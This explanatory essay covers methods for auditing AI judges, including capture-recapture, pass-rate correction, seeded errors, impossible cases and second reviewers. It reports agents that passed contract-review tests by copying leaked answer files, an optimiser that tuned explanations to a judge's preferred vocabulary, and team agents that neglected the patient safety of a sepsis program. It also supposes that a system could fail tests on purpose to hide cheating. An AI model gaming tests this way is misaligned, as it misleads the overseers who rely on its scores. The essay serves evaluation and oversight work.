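Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after a review. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that Eick and colleagues, who introduced the method to software engineering, applied it to 13 reviews in which nobody knew the true number of faults. Those reviews therefore couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

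The calculation depends on the judges missing errors independently. If there were another 50 errors that neither judge could see, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 75, although the true total would be 125. Weaker forms of dependence also make the estimate too low. If X and Y tend to notice the same errors and have 48 in common rather than 40, the estimate is 62.5. Their lists then contain 62 different errors, so it would look as if they had found nearly everything.

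AI judges often share blind spots. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated 96.0 percent of the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated 50.3 percent. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that, in reviews of research on microbes and cancer, AI models tended to name the same limitations as one another, whereas human experts generally named different ones.

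Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly shared failures can distort the estimate by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents and cutting off two activity logs at the same time. Each run had 316 to 353 actions. Estimates from the two logs were 54 actions too low on average, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

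Theodoro then added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. This record also missed actions, such as changes that an agent later undid, but for a different reason. With this record added, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Technical problems had excluded another 23 runs, and counting them all as failures would lower the result to 269 of 300.

By analogy, the same reasoning about logs suggests pairing an AI judge with a check that fails in a different way. For code, that check could be a program that runs the code on random inputs. Two AI judges with different instructions are a much weaker pair.

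False alarms raise the estimate instead, because they lengthen each judge's list but rarely appear on both. If ten of X's findings and ten of Y's were false alarms, the lists would contain 50 and 40 real errors, with 40 in common, and the estimate would fall from 75 to 50. Someone must therefore confirm each reported error before the calculation.

Even when the method works, it may not be precise enough to help. Theodoro cites Kansal, who used several AI judges to estimate the number of labelling errors. The intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count.

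### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows a judge's two error rates can work backwards from its pass rate to the share of outputs that are sound. Rearranging the earlier equation for the pass rate gives

p = (g − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

where p is the share of sound outputs and g is the pass rate. For a judge with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 40 percent, a pass rate of 75 percent implies (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 70 percent sound. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges.

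The correction is most reliable when TPR and FPR are far apart. Here they differ by 50 points, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a two-point error in the corrected figure. If they differed by only 10 points, it would become a ten-point error.

Developers often want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, which assumes that the rates stay the same. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

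That assumption can fail badly when the outputs come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 percentage points on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 9 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one of the two subjects Fiedler examined, using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

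The correction can make a comparison worse. Suppose 70 percent of outputs are sound in both the old and new versions of a system, but the new version's bad outputs are more convincing, so the judge's FPR rises from 40 to 50 percent. The pass rate then rises from 75 to 78 percent. Corrected with the old FPR, the share of sound outputs appears to rise from 70 to 76 percent, which doubles the false improvement from 3 points to 6.

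Jiapeng Li found this problem in real comparisons between versions of programming agents. With uncorrected pass rates, the estimated difference between an old and a new version was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's pass rate with error rates from the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points.

#### When the error rates are uncertain

A developer with few labelled outputs knows the error rates only roughly. If the TPR is between 85 and 95 percent, the FPR is between 35 and 45 percent, and 75 percent of outputs pass, the share of sound outputs could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

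Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, proposed a way to narrow this down in April 2026. The developer needs a small set of outputs with both human and AI verdicts, and a much larger set with only AI verdicts. The method looks for the values of p, TPR and FPR that make all these verdicts most likely, but it considers only error rates within the chosen ranges. Written in terms of sound outputs rather than failures, it maximises

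n₁₁ ln(p × TPR) + n₁₀ ln(p × (1 − TPR)) + n₀₁ ln((1 − p) × FPR) + n₀₀ ln((1 − p) × (1 − FPR)) + m₁ ln(g) + m₀ ln(1 − g)

The four n terms count outputs in the small set. The first digit of each subscript is 1 if a person found the output sound, and the second is 1 if the AI judge passed it. In the large set, m₁ is the number of passes and m₀ the number of rejections. The pass rate g depends on p, TPR and FPR, as before.

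The ranges come from the small human-labeled set. If the judge passed 90 of 100 sound outputs in that set, for instance, the method would constrain the TPR to between about 86 and 93 percent. More human labels narrow the ranges.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. Its mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was up to about 9 percent lower than that of comparable methods. Allowing the judge's error rate to vary with its confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent. Most of the benefit came when there were few human labels.

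However, the estimate will be biased if the ranges exclude the true error rates. Their analysis of the simplest case shows that collecting more data with the same wrong values doesn't remove the bias. Ranges taken from an older system's outputs could easily be wrong in this way.

### Seeded errors

The developer can also plant outputs with known errors among the judge's normal work. If the judge catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The developer should also plant outputs known to be sound, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

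Seeding can also help estimate the number of real errors. Suppose the same judge catches 80% of seeded errors and finds 60 real ones. If it catches real errors at the same rate, there are 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75, in total. But errors that people can plant may be easier to find than real ones. If the judge catches only half of the real errors, there are 120.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers by planting errors in research manuscripts, shows why this worry is reasonable. In one type of error, the introduction claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave the original figure of 2.25. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the two passages, without knowing anything about the subject. But a real experimental mistake might leave the whole manuscript consistent.

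Seeds can also be harder to catch than typical errors. In the medical notes experiment by Fox and colleagues, judges were much worse at noticing missing facts than false ones, so the catch rate depended heavily on which kind the researchers planted. A developer can check whether seeds are realistic by comparing the judge's catch rate on them with its catch rate on real errors discovered later. The best seeds may be real mistakes from past work, as long as the judge hasn't seen them in training.

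### Cases that no honest system can pass

A different kind of planted case tests whether the system under review is cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) proposed that developers include cases no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is a warning sign of cheating.

The idea came from a set of 47 tests for reviewing contracts that accidentally included one faulty case, whose answer key treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. Some AI agents still passed all 47 tests because they had found files with earlier results and copied the expected answers. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' access to tools, the score fell to 68.1 percent.

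These cases require few resources, and they can reveal leaked answers even if the developer doesn't know how the leak happened. But a system that cheats selectively could fail the impossible case on purpose, as Wahi acknowledges. A pass might also mean that the judge accepts almost anything, so the developer still has to find the cause.

Audits that use impossible cases don't detect a system that has only learned what the judge likes. In another of Wahi's tests, an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's instructions so that its explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the model's reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, although the model was no better at identifying faults.

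### Rewarded outside challenge

A developer can publish outputs that the judge has approved and pay anyone who proves one of them wrong. Someone other than the team that built the judge should decide whether a challenge succeeds.

The reward must be large enough to cover the cost of searching. Suppose 1 percent of passed outputs are bad, an outsider catches half of the bad ones, and checking an output costs $50. Each check then has a 0.5 percent chance of earning the reward, so the outsider breaks even at a reward of $10,000. As the judge improves, bad outputs become rarer and the reward has to rise.

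Patent challenges suggest that outsiders can find errors that every internal check missed, mostly by bringing new documents. Outsiders who use the same AI models as the developer may add much less.

Challengers choose what to attack, so their successes don't show how common errors are. Seeding, which means secretly including outputs with known faults, can help the developer estimate this. If the developer seeds 50 faulty outputs and challengers report 30, the challengers are finding about 60 percent of that kind of error. The developer should reveal the faults afterwards so that nobody relies on those outputs.

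### Second reviewers

Random re-review checks a sample of outputs after the decision. A second reviewer can instead check every output before it takes effect, as happens at the US patent office when primary examiners approve junior examiners' actions, and at the European office when teams examine applications.

It is hard to tell how many errors either scheme prevents, because the examiners who work without a second reviewer also have less time.

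In theory, a second judge can help a lot. If two judges each miss 20 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 4 percent. But shared blind spots limit the gain. If half of the faults that each judge misses are invisible to both, the pair will miss about 11 percent.

The benefit of a second judge can disappear if each judge relies on the other. Suppose two judges who would each miss 20 percent of faults alone become less careful and miss 50 percent each. Even if their errors are independent, the pair misses 25 percent, which is worse than one careful judge. The pair breaks even with one careful judge when each misses about 45 percent.

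*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this behaviour in teams of AI agents. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

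With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program.

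To find out why, they had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only 4 points higher after accounting for these three behaviours.

This is fairly good evidence that agents in teams left the overall result to someone else. One weakness is that the model reading the transcripts already knew how each program had performed, although it had to quote evidence for everything it recorded. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was mostly smaller and the same behaviours explained less of it.

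In the most reliable remedy, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Together these raised the safety score by 32 points over the ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15.

These agents were all Claude models, and they were writing software rather than judging it, so applying the result to AI judges is an inference. Acting on it would take little effort, however. The developer can make one judge responsible for the whole output and hide the other judges' verdicts from it. The developer can then seed errors in the output to test whether that judge still checks carefully when told that others are checking too.

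A second reviewer may also be unable to find the problem by reading. Wahi's system had an AI reviewer approve changes to another model's instructions before tests measured their effect. Over about 50 rounds, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, which made performance worse. One cut the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

### Which design catches which failure

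In the table, "yes" means the design can reveal the failure. T marks answers based on tests with patent examiners, AI models or activity logs, and R marks answers based only on reasoning.

| Design | Rushed judging | Leniency drift | Differences between judges | Shared blind spots | Outputs adapted to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-review | Finds the errors, not the cause (R) | Yes, if repeated (R) | Yes, with enough items per judge (R) | No, if the re-reviewer works the same way (T) | Yes, if the re-reviewer is harder to fool (T) |
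| Randomised budgets | Yes (T) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Fixed test set | Only if the test uses the live budget (R) | Yes (T) | Yes, on the test items (T) | Only if the answers come from a better source (R) | No (T) |
| Overlapping assignment | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (T) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Estimate from two judges' lists | No (R) | No (R) | Partly, by comparing catch rates (R) | No (T) | No (R) |
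| Corrected pass rate | No (R) | Only with new labels (R) | Yes, if each judge has its own labels (R) | No, if the labels share them (R) | No, with old error rates (T) |
| Seeded errors | Yes, if run at both budgets (R) | Yes, if repeated (R) | Yes (T) | Only for faults people can plant (T) | No (R) |
| Impossible cases | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Only leaked answers (T) |
| Rewarded outside challenge | Finds the errors, not the cause (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes, if outsiders bring new evidence (T) | Partly (R) |
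| Second reviewer | Partly, if not rushed too (R) | No (R) | Partly, through disagreements (R) | No (T) | Partly, if harder to fool (R) |
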